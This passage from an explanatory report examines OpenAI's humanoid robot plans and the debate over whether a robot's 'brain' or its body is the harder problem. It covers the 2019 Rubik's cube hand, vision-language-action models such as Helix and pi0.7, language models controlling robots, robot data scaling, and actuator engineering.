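The listings also don't show that a complete robot exists. Many of the jobs are for early-stage development. OpenAI's *Electrical Engineer, Robotics* begins with "early concept exploration", and the technician in OpenAI's *Prototyping Lab Technician, Robotics* would build prototypes and run experiments on them. OpenAI could have a walking machine and still need these people for the next version. But if it was only starting to design its motors in the fall of 2026, a robot shown in 2027 would either contain very new actuators or use parts from other makers.

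OpenAI could design the critical parts of its robots itself and pay others to make them. The motor listing is about repeatable production in low volumes, and the actuator designer would work with manufacturing partners. OpenAI also issued a request for proposals to manufacture robotics equipment in the United States, according to Business Insider. Companies normally issue such requests to find outside suppliers. Some commentators did see signs that OpenAI would manufacture robots itself, and Altman encouraged that reading in May when he sought engineers to help "program and manufacture robots that are useful for society", as Ticong reported.

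### The reorganization of November 2026

The new arrangement separates OpenAI's robotics researchers from its hardware and applied robotics teams. Shao reported that the researchers now belong to the main research team under Mark Chen, the chief research officer, while the others moved to the Applied organization, which reports to Greg Brockman. The change seems to have come quickly. OpenAI had booked a stand at CoRL, a leading conference on robot learning held in Austin that week, but the stand was empty when Fortune visited.

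OpenAI's explanation is that its researchers changed their minds about where a robot's intelligence will come from. At the start of 2026 they expected to build it on video models such as Sora. The spokesperson told Shao that the company's general models, including GPT-6 Astra, have since shown that they can control robots directly. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, describes an Nvidia study in which an agent running GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 74.8 percent of attempts on a simulated object-handling test, while the specialized robot models on the same leaderboard reached 51.0 percent. O’Shei doubts that simulation results will carry over to a factory, where a model running in a distant data center may respond too slowly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI apparently now regards robotics as "no longer a special problem".

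Money may have mattered too. OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its most recent quarter, and it was trying to close a funding round and prepare for a possible share sale in early 2027. Altman had told staff the year before to abandon "side quests". Custom motors and many robot operators are expensive, and OpenAI would have had a reason to stop presenting them as a separate venture if it wanted to look focused to investors.

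In 2020, OpenAI also moved its robotics researchers to other work because more general methods were advancing faster, but that time it stopped robotics research altogether. This time it has kept the hardware staff, and Song found robotics jobs paying up to $485,000 still on its site after the news broke. The spokesperson said OpenAI remained committed to bringing general-purpose robots into the world, a commitment that has no date and isn't specific to humanoids.

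The reorganization could help or hurt the humanoid project. The researchers now work alongside the people who train OpenAI's strongest models, which could help, since Altman has said that the brain matters most. But the team had stressed in its job listings the value of developing hardware and software together, and the two groups now report to different executives. Shao's article still gives 2027 as Altman's target for a first public demonstration.

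## OpenAI's robot-hand experiments of 2018 and 2019

OpenAI's first robotics team published two results that bear on Altman's claim that a robot's brain is harder to make than its body. In 2018 the team showed a robot hand turning a block to one requested position after another, and in October 2019 it showed the hand solving a Rubik's cube. The team bought the hand, a model on sale since 2005, and put most of its effort into control. The experiments are therefore a fairly good test of how much more an existing machine can do with better software.

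### The hand in its cage

The Shadow Dexterous Hand has five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom, compared with seven for a typical robot arm (OpenAI, *Learning dexterity*). Twenty motors in its base move the joints by pulling on tendons. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) attribute the hand's limited adoption to the difficulty of controlling such a complex device.

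The team mounted the hand in a cage with 16 motion-capture cameras, which tracked markers on the fingertips, and three ordinary color cameras. A separate neural network used the color images to estimate the block's position and orientation. The policy took in these measurements about 12 times a second and chose how far each joint should move. The hand also has touch sensors, but the team did not use them because their readings vary with conditions such as air pressure and temperature, which are hard to simulate. The policy therefore had no direct measure of how hard the fingers were pressing.

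The policy learned entirely in simulation, by reinforcement learning and without human demonstrations. At each step its reward was

$$r_t = d_t - d_{t+1}$$

where $d_t$ is the angle between the block's current orientation and the requested one, so any turn in the right direction earned something. Reaching the goal earned 5 more points and dropping the block cost 20.

### Domain randomization

The simulator was only a rough copy of the real hand. It applied torque directly to the joints, with no tendons in between, and it treated the fingertips and the block as perfectly rigid. To keep the policy from depending on these simplifications, the team used domain randomization, which means training in a great many slightly different simulations so that the real world looks like one more variation. It worked as follows:

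1. At the start of each attempt, the computer drew new physical properties and kept them until the attempt ended. Masses ranged from half to one and a half times their standard value, friction varied by up to 30 percent either way, and the block's size by up to 5 percent.
2. The computer added faults that the simulator lacked, including delayed commands, slack in the motors, small random pushes on the block and tracking markers that briefly froze.
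3. For the vision network, it also changed the lighting, the camera positions and the colors and textures of every object.
4. The policy earned its reward in the same way in all these worlds, so it could score well only with movements that worked across them.

The policy also had a memory, which let it adjust to whichever world it was in. After the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, researchers could use its memory to predict correctly, in 80 percent of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. On the real hand, policies without memory did much worse.

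The policy needed about three years of simulated experience to learn the task in a single fixed simulation, and about 100 years to reach the same level with randomization. Many computers ran simulations in parallel, so the 100 years took about 50 hours of real time.

The team then counted how many goals in a row the real hand could reach before it dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one goal or reached 50. Over ten trials the median was 13, with a range from one to the limit of 50. A policy trained without randomization had a median of zero, which is strong evidence that the method worked. Randomization didn't entirely close the gap between simulation and reality, since the policy trained with it had a median of 50 in simulation. The method also didn't extend easily to other shapes. After further training on an eight-sided prism the median was five, and with a ball the team never got more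 than a few rotations in a row. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling was nonetheless "kind of amazed" by the 2018 work, according to MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube*.

### Ranges that widen automatically

In 2018 the team had chosen the ranges by hand, tuning them a lot against the real robot. This made the result fragile. When the team reran the 2018 policy about a year later, after changes to the hand and its surroundings, the median fell from 13 to 2.

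Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, replaced the hand-picked ranges with automatic domain randomization. Each property $i$, such as the weight of the cube, has a range from $\phi_i^L$ to $\phi_i^H$, and each simulation draws its value evenly from that range. At first both ends equal a value calibrated to the real robot, so there is only one world to master. The program then regularly sets one property to the edge of its range, runs the policy there and counts its successes. After 240 such runs it takes the average, $\bar{p}$, and moves the edge by a small step $\Delta$. For the upper edge the rule is

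$$\phi_i^H \leftarrow \begin{cases} \phi_i^H + \Delta & \text{if } \bar{p} \ge 20 \\ \phi_i^H - \Delta & \text{if } \bar{p} \le 10 \end{cases}$$

and the lower edge moves in the mirror-image way. Training gets harder only as fast as the policy improves. By the end, the simulated cube could be anywhere from 4.9 to 6.6 centimeters wide and weigh from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity ranged from 6 to 14 meters per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth.

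The team first tested this method on the block. After about two weeks of training with equal computing power, the policy with automatic ranges had a median of 11.5 rotations on the real hand, compared with 1 for the policy with the old hand-picked ranges. A policy trained for longer at larger scale reached 42.

### The Rubik's cube

A standard program, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out the moves needed to solve the Rubik's Cube, and the neural network learned to carry them out with the fingers. To keep the task manageable, the team reduced it to two kinds of move: flipping the whole cube to bring a different face to the top, and rotating the top face a quarter turn.

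According to OpenAI's 2019 announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand*, the team began work in May 2017 and had solved the cube in simulation by July. Getting a real hand to do it took another 27 months. The final policy trained for several months on 64 GPUs and about 29,000 CPU cores, and accumulated roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

In the formal test, the hand scrambled a solved cube, which is as hard as solving a scrambled one and easier to set up consistently. The scramble took 43 moves, made up of 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. Most of the tests used an electronic cube that transmitted the angles of its faces over Bluetooth, while the cameras tracked only its position and orientation. Each policy had ten trials.

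| Training | Source of face angles | Average moves completed | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy as above | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The 20 percent figure comes from two successes in ten trials, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. A third trial ended one move short. The table also shows how much of the gain came from the scale of training. The two policies that trained for two weeks had equal computing power, and neither got halfway through the scramble. The successful policy trained for months longer, and the team also improved the simulator and the network during that time.

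### Gloves, a giraffe and broken tendons

The team interfered with the hand while it worked, in ways it had not encountered in training. It put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand could still perform several flips and turns under each condition, but Akkaya and colleagues did not measure how much worse it did.

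OpenAI's researchers measured the policy's adaptation in simulation, over 10,000 trials. The policy took about 5.6 seconds for its first flip of the cube and about 4 seconds after it had adapted. When the researchers disabled a random joint partway through, failures jumped and then gradually declined as the policy adjusted, although it never fully compensated for the lost joint.

Andrychowicz and colleagues called hardware breakage one of the main challenges of the 2018 work. The wrist joint that carried most of the weight broke most often, and repairs could change the hand's behavior enough to make results hard to compare. With that joint locked, the median number of rotations rose from 13 to 28.5. For the cube, the team worked with the Shadow Robot Company to strengthen parts that kept breaking. A larger pulley in the wrist more than tripled the life of its tendon, and better tensioners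 made the finger tendons last five to ten times as long. The team also built a monitoring system to detect tendon breaks as they happened.

OpenAI stressed in its announcement that the hand was about 15 years old and only the software was new. This supports Altman's view of the brain, since better control let an old hand do something nobody had managed with it before. But the hand had to keep working long enough to test the policy, and the team had to spend part of its time on pulleys and tendons.

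### The dispute over the claim

The announcement drew criticism within days, most prominently from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) lists his objections: an existing algorithm had solved the puzzle, the success rate was low, the skill did not extend to other objects, and both the hand and the cube had special equipment. Marcus thought the work impressive but suggested a title such as "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning".

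The complaint about the algorithm was the weakest, at least against the written announcement, which named Kociemba's algorithm and explained its role. The robot-learning researcher Alex Irpan noted that OpenAI's video did not mention it, but he thought this unimportant because using an existing solver does not make the cube easier to handle. Irpan (2019) was more bothered by the sensors. The announcement gave the success rates of 60 and 20 percent without disclosing that they depended on a cube that reported its own state, and it mentioned the electronic cube only in a list of prototypes. The 60 percent figure was also easy to misread. It was the success rate for getting halfway through the scramble, but Irpan, who had read the paper closely, described it as the rate for average scrambles.

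Wojciech Zaremba, who led OpenAI's team, answered Marcus point by point on Twitter. He acknowledged that results without sensors in the cube were "weaker", which he blamed on the vision system. When Marcus said that the success rate without them was zero for a fully scrambled cube, Zaremba wrote, "Not true Gary." The paper's results support Marcus, since the hand completed none of its ten full scrambles with cameras alone. Zaremba may have been thinking of the half scrambles, or of trials that the paper left out. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, complained of "bad faith criticism".

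Others objected mainly to the publicity. Liang and Kurenkov, in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*, wrote that OpenAI had shared the work with journalists before most researchers could see it, so news stories appeared on the day of the announcement. In one headline, The Washington Post reported that the hand had learned to solve the cube "on its Own – Just Like A Human". Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University found the research interesting but called such press releases "weapons-grade".

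Irpan's more lasting criticism was of the method, which still needed a careful simulator even though randomization was supposed to make a crude one good enough. On a simplified cube, a policy trained in the original simulation averaged 4.8 turns. After the team modeled the finger joints better and calibrated them against the real hand, the average rose to 14.3. Randomization also cannot supply physics that a simulator leaves out. Irpan gave the example of a pair of magnets. If the simulator has no magnetism, varying their weight or friction will never teach a policy how they move. Irpan saw two possible futures, one in which enough computing makes simulation sufficient for everything and another in which simulation only gives robots a start before they learn from real data.

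### What carried over

OpenAI closed the team about a year after the Rubik's Cube result, largely because it lacked data, but other groups kept improving the method and made it much cheaper. *DeXtreme* (2022) describes a block-turning policy trained with automatic randomization in two and a half days on eight graphics processors. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* traces this line of work from OpenAI's experiments to systems that need far less equipment. One of them, HORA, trained only on simulated cylinders and could then rotate dozens of real objects about one axis using only the hand's joint sensors.

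Training in simulation has since become routine for walking, while developers have relied more on teleoperated demonstrations for picking things up and putting them down. According to the survey, simulation is still the main method for turning objects within the hand and for skills that depend on controlling force, because people find those hard to demonstrate through a robot. Developers' choice of method may therefore reflect how easily people can demonstrate each skill.

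## Is the "brain" the harder problem? Experiments in robot learning

One way to test whether a robot's brain or its body is the weak part is to have a person control the robot. If the operator can fold a shirt with it and the robot's own policy cannot, the motors and grippers are good enough for the job and the policy is the weak part. In April 2026 Physical Intelligence, a robot-learning company in which OpenAI invested, compared a model with human operators in this way. It had trained the model, called π0.7, to fold laundry with two small, light arms. It then ran the model on two large industrial arms, for which it had no folding data, and asked the operators who had recorded the original examples to try the large arms too. These operators had an average of 375 hours of teleoperation experience. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the model succeeded as often as they did.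 The Decoder puts the model's success rate at 80 percent.

On that job the policy was no longer clearly the weak part. The large arms are heavy and their grippers imprecise, which hampered the human operators as well as the model. But the operators would probably have improved with practice, and cloth doesn't require much precision, since a grip that lands a centimeter off still works. Altman's claim that the brain is the harder problem is more plausible for work that differs every time, such as tidying a stranger's kitchen.

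### How Helix turns a request into movement

Figure's *Helix*, announced in February 2025, pairs a small, fast policy with a large, slow vision-language model trained on pictures and text from the internet.

The slow network, which Figure calls System 2, has 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Seven to nine times a second, it takes in a camera image, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and the words of the request. It outputs a latent vector, a list of numbers that condenses the parts of the scene and the request that matter for the task. The fast network, System 1, has only 80 million parameters. It combines the latest vector with new images and joint readings, and outputs target positions for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second, controlling 35 degrees of freedom in all.

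System 1 therefore produces about 25 sets of targets for each new vector. If someone nudges the cup while the hand is approaching, System 1 can correct the reach immediately, because it has its own view of the scene. If the person instead asks for the plate, the hand keeps moving toward the cup until System 2 produces a new vector, at least a tenth of a second later.

Both networks learned from the same 500 hours or so of teleoperated recordings. The recordings had no written instructions, so Figure cut them into clips and used another vision-language model to write the instruction that would have led to each action. Training used errors in the joint targets to adjust System 1 and then, through the vector, System 2, so the two networks developed the content of the vector together. On a real robot the vector is always slightly out of date, so Figure reproduced that delay in training to teach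 System 1 to work with old information. Helix also estimates how much of a task is complete, and the software uses that estimate to determine when to start the next task.

Figure reported that its robots picked up thousands of unfamiliar objects, including a toy cactus when someone asked for "the desert item". The company gave neither the number of attempts nor a success rate, so although Helix is good evidence that the design can work, its reliability is unclear. The design has spread to *GR00T N1* (2025), Nvidia's open model for humanoids, which also uses a slow network to interpret the scene and a fast one to control movement.

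The first Helix controlled only the upper body. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, published a year later, describes a version with a third network, System 0, that controls the whole body, including the legs. System 0 has 10 million parameters and runs 1,000 times a second to keep the robot balanced while System 1 moves the hands. Figure trained it on more than 1,000 hours of human motion, in over 200,000 simulated environments with the kind of randomization that OpenAI used for its robot hand. It replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. In Figure's video, a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes, in 61 actions and without an operator, but Figure again gives no success rate.

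### Smooth movement from a slow model

A robot that waited for its model before every movement would move jerkily. Most vision-language-action models avoid this by producing a short sequence of future commands at once, called an action chunk. π0.7, which has about 5 billion parameters, outputs 50 commands at a time, enough for one second on a robot that takes 50 per second. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, then switches to a new chunk based on newer images.

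As Ai, Amin and colleagues explain in *π0.7* (2026), training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded chunks as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta\left(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t\right)\right]$$

Here $a_{t:t+H}$ is the run of commands that starts at time $t$, $o_{t-T:t}$ is what the robot has sensed up to then, and $C_t$ is the instruction and any other guidance. Minimizing the squared error would be simpler, but if some operators reached around a bottle to the left and others to the right, the smallest average error comes from reaching down the middle, into the bottle. π0.7 instead uses flow matching, which turns random numbers into one plausible sequence of commands in five steps, so the robot tends to reach around one side or the other.

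Joining one chunk to the next is a separate difficulty, because the arm keeps moving while the model computes, and a chunk that began from the arm's old position would make it jump. Physical Intelligence's solution, real-time chunking, feeds the commands the robot is about to execute back into the model, which continues from them. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 with delays of up to 12 commands, or 240 milliseconds.

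Running commands in chunks makes a robot's motion smoother but slows its reactions somewhat. A robot that must finish 15 commands before using a new chunk moves for 0.3 seconds, and in that time a dropped cup falls 44 centimeters.

### The same tasks with different brains

If the brain matters most, changing the policy should change the results a lot. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compared four policies on physical robots that had to clean a dish, put a sponge in a pot, unzip a bag and fold a pair of shorts. π0, an early Physical Intelligence model, succeeded about 72 percent of the time, and ACT, a much smaller imitation-learning policy, 48 percent. With objects not in the training data, π0's success rate dropped by about 13 percent and ACT's fell to 5 percent. Two other large models, OpenVLA and RDT-1B, succeeded only about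 13 percent of the time even with familiar objects.

This strongly supports Altman's view, because the choice of policy determined whether the robot usually worked or usually failed. It also shows that a large model isn't enough. The benchmark attributes the two weak policies' results to too little adaptation to the robot and tasks.

*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) isolates one part of that preparation, an extra stage of pre-training. It compares VLAct, a model that had this stage, with a baseline that didn't, in 10 runs per task on a real robot. On short one-armed tasks, VLAct succeeded 92.5 percent of the time and the baseline 77.5 percent, a gap of only one or two runs per task that could be partly luck. The gap was much larger on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions, where VLAct scored 82.5 percent and the baseline 47.5 percent. These scores include partial credit, so a robot that completed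 two of the three steps in clearing a table earned two-thirds of a success.

Unfamiliar homes are a harder test, and Physical Intelligence has run it twice. For *π0.5* (2025), the company took wheeled robots with arms into three real homes that were not in the training data and asked them to put items in a drawer, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink. The robots succeeded consistently. A year later, Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four new kitchens and two new bedrooms, with sequences of three to six instructions, and it did significantly better than π0.5. They also checked whether the model followed instructions or just repeated what was in its training data, where robots clearing a table always put trash in the bin and dishes in a tub. When told to do the reverse, π0.7 did so much more often than earlier models.

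The company's best-known example is an air fryer. Its staff searched the training data for similar tasks and found two recordings of robots closing an air fryer, along with some from an outside dataset. When π0.7 was asked to load a sweet potato into one, it made a few false starts and did part of the job. It did far better when a person talked it through the steps. One of the researchers said in an article reposted by BusinessGhana that an early version of the experiment had a 5 percent success rate, which rose to 95 percent after half an hour spent rewording the instructions. The model could already make the necessary movements but couldn't put them in order by itself. The company later used the coaching sessions to train a planner that gives the instructions in place of the person.

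Other companies report similar flexibility. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* ("The Gen1.5 model brings important progress"), describes a robot running GEN-1.5, a model from the company Generalist. Researchers taught the robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana sideways on the table and swept with it.

### What more data buys

Ai and colleagues measured how much certain kinds of data contribute by leaving them out. Their training set included recordings of earlier models, many of them clumsy and some of them failures. Each recording was labeled with its speed, its quality on a scale of one to five, and any mistakes. They trained one version of π0.7 without the recordings of earlier models and another with all the recordings but no labels. Both did worse than the full model at making espresso, building boxes and folding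 laundry, and the difference was greatest in the number of successes per hour.

The labels matter because a model that copies good and bad examples alike performs somewhere in between. Labels let the model learn what failure looks like, and at run time its users request quality five and no mistakes. In further experiments, Ai and colleagues found that more varied data improved performance when the model had this extra information. Performance therefore improves with more data, but the number of hours is a poor guide to the size of the improvement.

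The number of hours is still very small compared with what language models train on. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the shortfall a 100,000-year data gap in the 2025 *Science Robotics* editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*. He calculated the figure by converting the words and images used to train a large vision-language model into time at standard rates.

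A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours, and Figure's 500 hours are three weeks. A fleet of working robots would collect data much faster:

$$1{,}000 \text{ robots} \times 10 \text{ hours} \times 365 \text{ days} = 3.65 \text{ million hours a year}$$

Such a fleet would record 7,300 times as much data in a year as Figure used for Helix, but it would need 240 years to reach Goldberg's total. A fleet of 100,000 robots would need about two and a half years. OpenAI reportedly had about 100 data collectors at the start of 2026. If each recorded six usable hours a day, 250 days a year, they would produce 150,000 hours a year. That is more than enough for a model like Helix, but less than a five-thousandth of Goldberg's total.

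The comparison probably overstates the problem. A policy built on a vision-language model already benefits from those 100,000 years, so it needs robot data to learn how to move but not to learn what a cup is. But a robot that carries the same crate a thousand times a day adds hours of data without much variety, so 3.65 million hours from a warehouse may be less useful than a small fraction of that from many different homes.

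Fleets are also hard to start, because nobody will pay for 1,000 robots that don't yet work. In the talk *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots that do narrow jobs well enough to be worth buying. Their data then improves the next version, which more customers buy. Goldberg has an interest in this route as chief scientist of two robotics companies, Ambi Robotics and Jacobi Robotics, but it is also the only one in which customers pay for the data. According to O’Shei, the MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake made the related point that companies with robots on factory floors collect site-specific data that general datasets cannot reproduce.

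Video of people is the cheapest alternative. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that as its models grew, they became able to transfer skills from human video to robots, which suggests that existing video could become more useful even if no more is recorded. Simulation can produce almost unlimited hours of training data, but it has the limitations that OpenAI ran into with its robot hand.

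World models, the predictive models whose development gave rise to OpenAI's second robotics team, are another way to learn from video. π0.7 uses one adapted from an image generator. Given the current camera view and an instruction such as "open the fridge door", it generates an image of the scene a few seconds later, with the gripper on the handle. The policy then only has to work out the movements that lead from one image to the other. The policy receives a new image at least every four seconds. These images helped most with awkward requests, such as picking up something to eat soup with.

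### Language models take the controls

If OpenAI's bet on general AI models succeeds, the shortage of robot data will matter less. Language models have contributed to robot control for years. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces the method to Google's RT-2 of 2023. To make it, Google took a language model that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. RT-2's largest version could produce only one to three commands a second.

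In September 2026 an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm. Without demonstrations, it painted a recognizable Golden Gate Bridge after several attempts. Astra uses the camera image to choose the gripper's next position, and ordinary software calculates the joint angles. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) ("The OpenAI of robotics turns out to be OpenAI itself?") reports that in tests it put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The puzzle piece is harder because it requires accuracy and a feel for contact, while the block can land anywhere in the bowl.

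Astra was also slow. A single decision took 18.56 seconds, and putting a pen in a holder took four hours and cost $55, according to Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) ("The Astra shock wave and 50 days in the robotics industry"). The same article mentions a loading job at a BMW plant that repeats every 37 seconds, about the time Astra needed for two decisions. When a tester let Astra control a four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands a second, the robot ran for only five seconds.

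*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) found a clearer advantage in a test for the AI data company Toloka. When a two-armed robot had to select the right object, Astra succeeded 90 percent of the time and conventional control software 30 percent, at a cost of about $5 per attempt. Astra can also supervise a faster policy. In an experiment that Huxiu describes, a vision-language-action model proposed several movements and Astra chose among them, which raised the success rate from 5.83 to 25.83 percent without retraining.

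The best test on a humanoid so far is a simulation, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), in which language models controlled a Unitree G1 with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

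| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Walk to a goal without disturbing a package | Every model, every time |
| Play a melody on a toy piano | Most models, most of the time; GPT-6.2 Astra every time |
| Add a number on an abacus | GPT-6.2 Astra every time |
| Fit a part onto a cart on a conveyor | GPT-6.2 Astra every time |
| Put a dish in the dishwasher rack | 5 successes in 90 attempts, all models together |
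| Put the laundry in the washing machine | No model got a single item in |

These models are good at working out what to do and at precise movements they can plan in advance. They are poor at handling cloth and placing dishes in a rack, tasks central to the personal robot Altman has imagined. Figure's robot did load a dishwasher, using a model trained on robot data, but Figure's video shows only that it did so at least once.

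On physical robots, the latest language models are further behind. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best one fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks in a leading real-robot test. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in computing. Even so, language models hold the first two places in Playground's index of robot policies, ahead of every model designed for robots. On 10 November, Google DeepMind released a new robot model, which Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) calls the company's most capable vision-language-action model. Yi's *刚被“死刑”的具身模型，被谷歌救了？* ("Has Google saved the robot models just sentenced to death?", 2026) reports that, a day earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 had led robotics researchers to ask whether such specialized models had a future.

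Advances in language models have therefore carried over to robots, and Playground's data suggests why. Among 21 language models, those that were better at writing code were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. That makes sense, because the models control the robots by writing code. However, the newest leading models are much better at controlling robots than their coding scores predict. Playground suggests that AI companies may have begun training their models specifically for robots, which would mean that part of the gain comes from work on robots after all.

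Playground calculates that if progress continued at the pace since September, the best model would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks within a year, taking about three minutes and costing $12 for each. At the pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter of them. The faster trend covers less than three months, and most of the rise came from two models released eight days apart, so the gap between the two forecasts is a fair measure of the uncertainty in OpenAI's plan.

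Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that one large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton expects robots to still need a small onboard model, since Astra is too large to run on a robot and is useless if the connection fails. The two views are closer than they sound. Helix's slow network, System 2, could already use a better language model, but the robot would still need System 1 to react in time to catch a slipping cup.

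### Why 99 percent is not enough

A success rate that sounds high for one movement can be poor for a whole job. If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, and any failure spoils the job, the job succeeds with probability $p^n$. With 20 steps at 99 percent each, that is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

so the robot fails almost one time in five. To complete 99 percent of such jobs it needs $0.99^{1/20}$, or about 99.95 percent, on every step. It can afford one error in 2,000 steps instead of one in 100. The last column below uses the 61 actions in Figure's dishwasher video.

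| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 61 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 4% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 54% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 94% |
| 99.95% | 99.8% | 99% | 97% |

Real robots can do better than this because some mistakes are recoverable. If the robot notices half its failures and retries those steps once, the 20-step job succeeds 90 percent of the time, without any improvement in the movements themselves. How much recovery helps depends on the job, since a robot can pick up a dropped sock but can't undo a broken glass. The value of recovery is one reason to include failures in the training data, as Physical Intelligence does.

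The experiments described here are far too small to establish reliability at this level. A policy that works 80 percent of the time will succeed in ten straight trials about one time in nine. To show with reasonable confidence that a step works 99.95 percent of the time, a company would need about 6,000 attempts without a failure. Laboratories rarely run that many, but a fleet of robots could do so in days.

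### Brooks and the missing sense of touch

In September 2025 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies such as Figure and Tesla were trying to teach hand skills from video alone. He thinks more of this data won't help, because human dexterity depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip, and they register pressure, vibration and an object starting to slip.

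Brooks's evidence includes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly, was slower at every stage and took four times as long overall.

Brooks also argued that speech recognition, image labeling and language models succeeded by learning from huge amounts of data that engineers had first put into a suitable form. They split sound into frequency bands, for instance, and text into short units. They could do this because people had spent a century or more recording and transmitting sound, pictures and writing. Nobody has a comparable technology for touch, he argued, so nobody knows what to record. He concluded that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Six months earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen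 Huang, had called the gap in robots' abilities "a few-years-away problem", as Scientific American reported.

Brooks has a commercial interest in the question because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why they are not humanoids. The match experiment also supports him less than it first appears, because the woman did light the match. She still had feeling in the rest of her hand, but the result suggests that a robot with little or no fingertip sensing might be able to do such jobs slowly.

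Some later results support the same conclusion. Brooks had cited a list of 15 challenges that his colleague Benjie Holson called a humanoid Olympics and that an eight-year-old could do. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence reported solving a series of "Robot Olympics" tasks after additional training on them. π0.7 later made a peanut butter sandwich and turned a shirt inside out without task-specific training. Its robots have simple two-fingered grippers, and the model receives camera images and joint positions but no touch data. These results are good evidence against the strongest version of Brooks's claim, that vision-based training cannot produce useful hand skills. They provide little evidence about jobs that require feeling with the fingers. Astra succeeded with the puzzle piece in only 2 of 20 attempts, which shows how badly a policy can do when contact matters.

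Figure responded by adding touch. Helix 02 takes input from fingertip sensors that can detect a force of three grams, about the weight of a paper clip, and from palm cameras that show objects the fingers hide from the head cameras. In Figure's videos, the robot removes a pill from an organizer, unscrews a bottle cap and pushes exactly five milliliters from a syringe. Without success rates or a comparison with the sensors switched off, outsiders can't tell how much the touch data contributed. Yet Figure credits the data with making these tasks possible, which concedes part of Brooks's point. Figure's claim also complicates Altman's division between brain and body, because the network could not use touch until Figure had built a hand with touch sensors.

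## How hard is the body? Engineering, parts and cost

Some people who follow the robot industry closely take the opposite view from Altman. *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (humanoid.guide, 2026) says the actuator, not the AI model, determines what a humanoid can do and what it costs. humanoid.guide sells this report to the industry, so it has a reason to stress the importance of actuators. Still, a full-size humanoid has 28 to 44 powered joints, and each must be strong, light and tough without overheating.

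### Inside an actuator

A small electric motor works best when it spins fast with little torque, while a shoulder turns slowly and needs a lot. The gearbox between them trades speed for torque. Suppose a robot holds a 5-kilogram crate at arm's length, 0.6 meters from its shoulder. The arm weighs 4 kilograms, and its weight acts at 0.3 meters. Gravity pulls on each kilogram with a force of 9.81 newtons, so the torque at the shoulder is

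$$\tau = 9.81 \times (5 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.3) \approx 41 \text{ newton-meters}$$

Almost 12 of those newton-meters go to holding up the arm itself. If the gearbox has a ratio of 100:1 and an efficiency of 80 percent, the motor can raise the crate with only

$$\frac{41}{100 \times 0.8} \approx 0.5 \text{ newton-meters}$$

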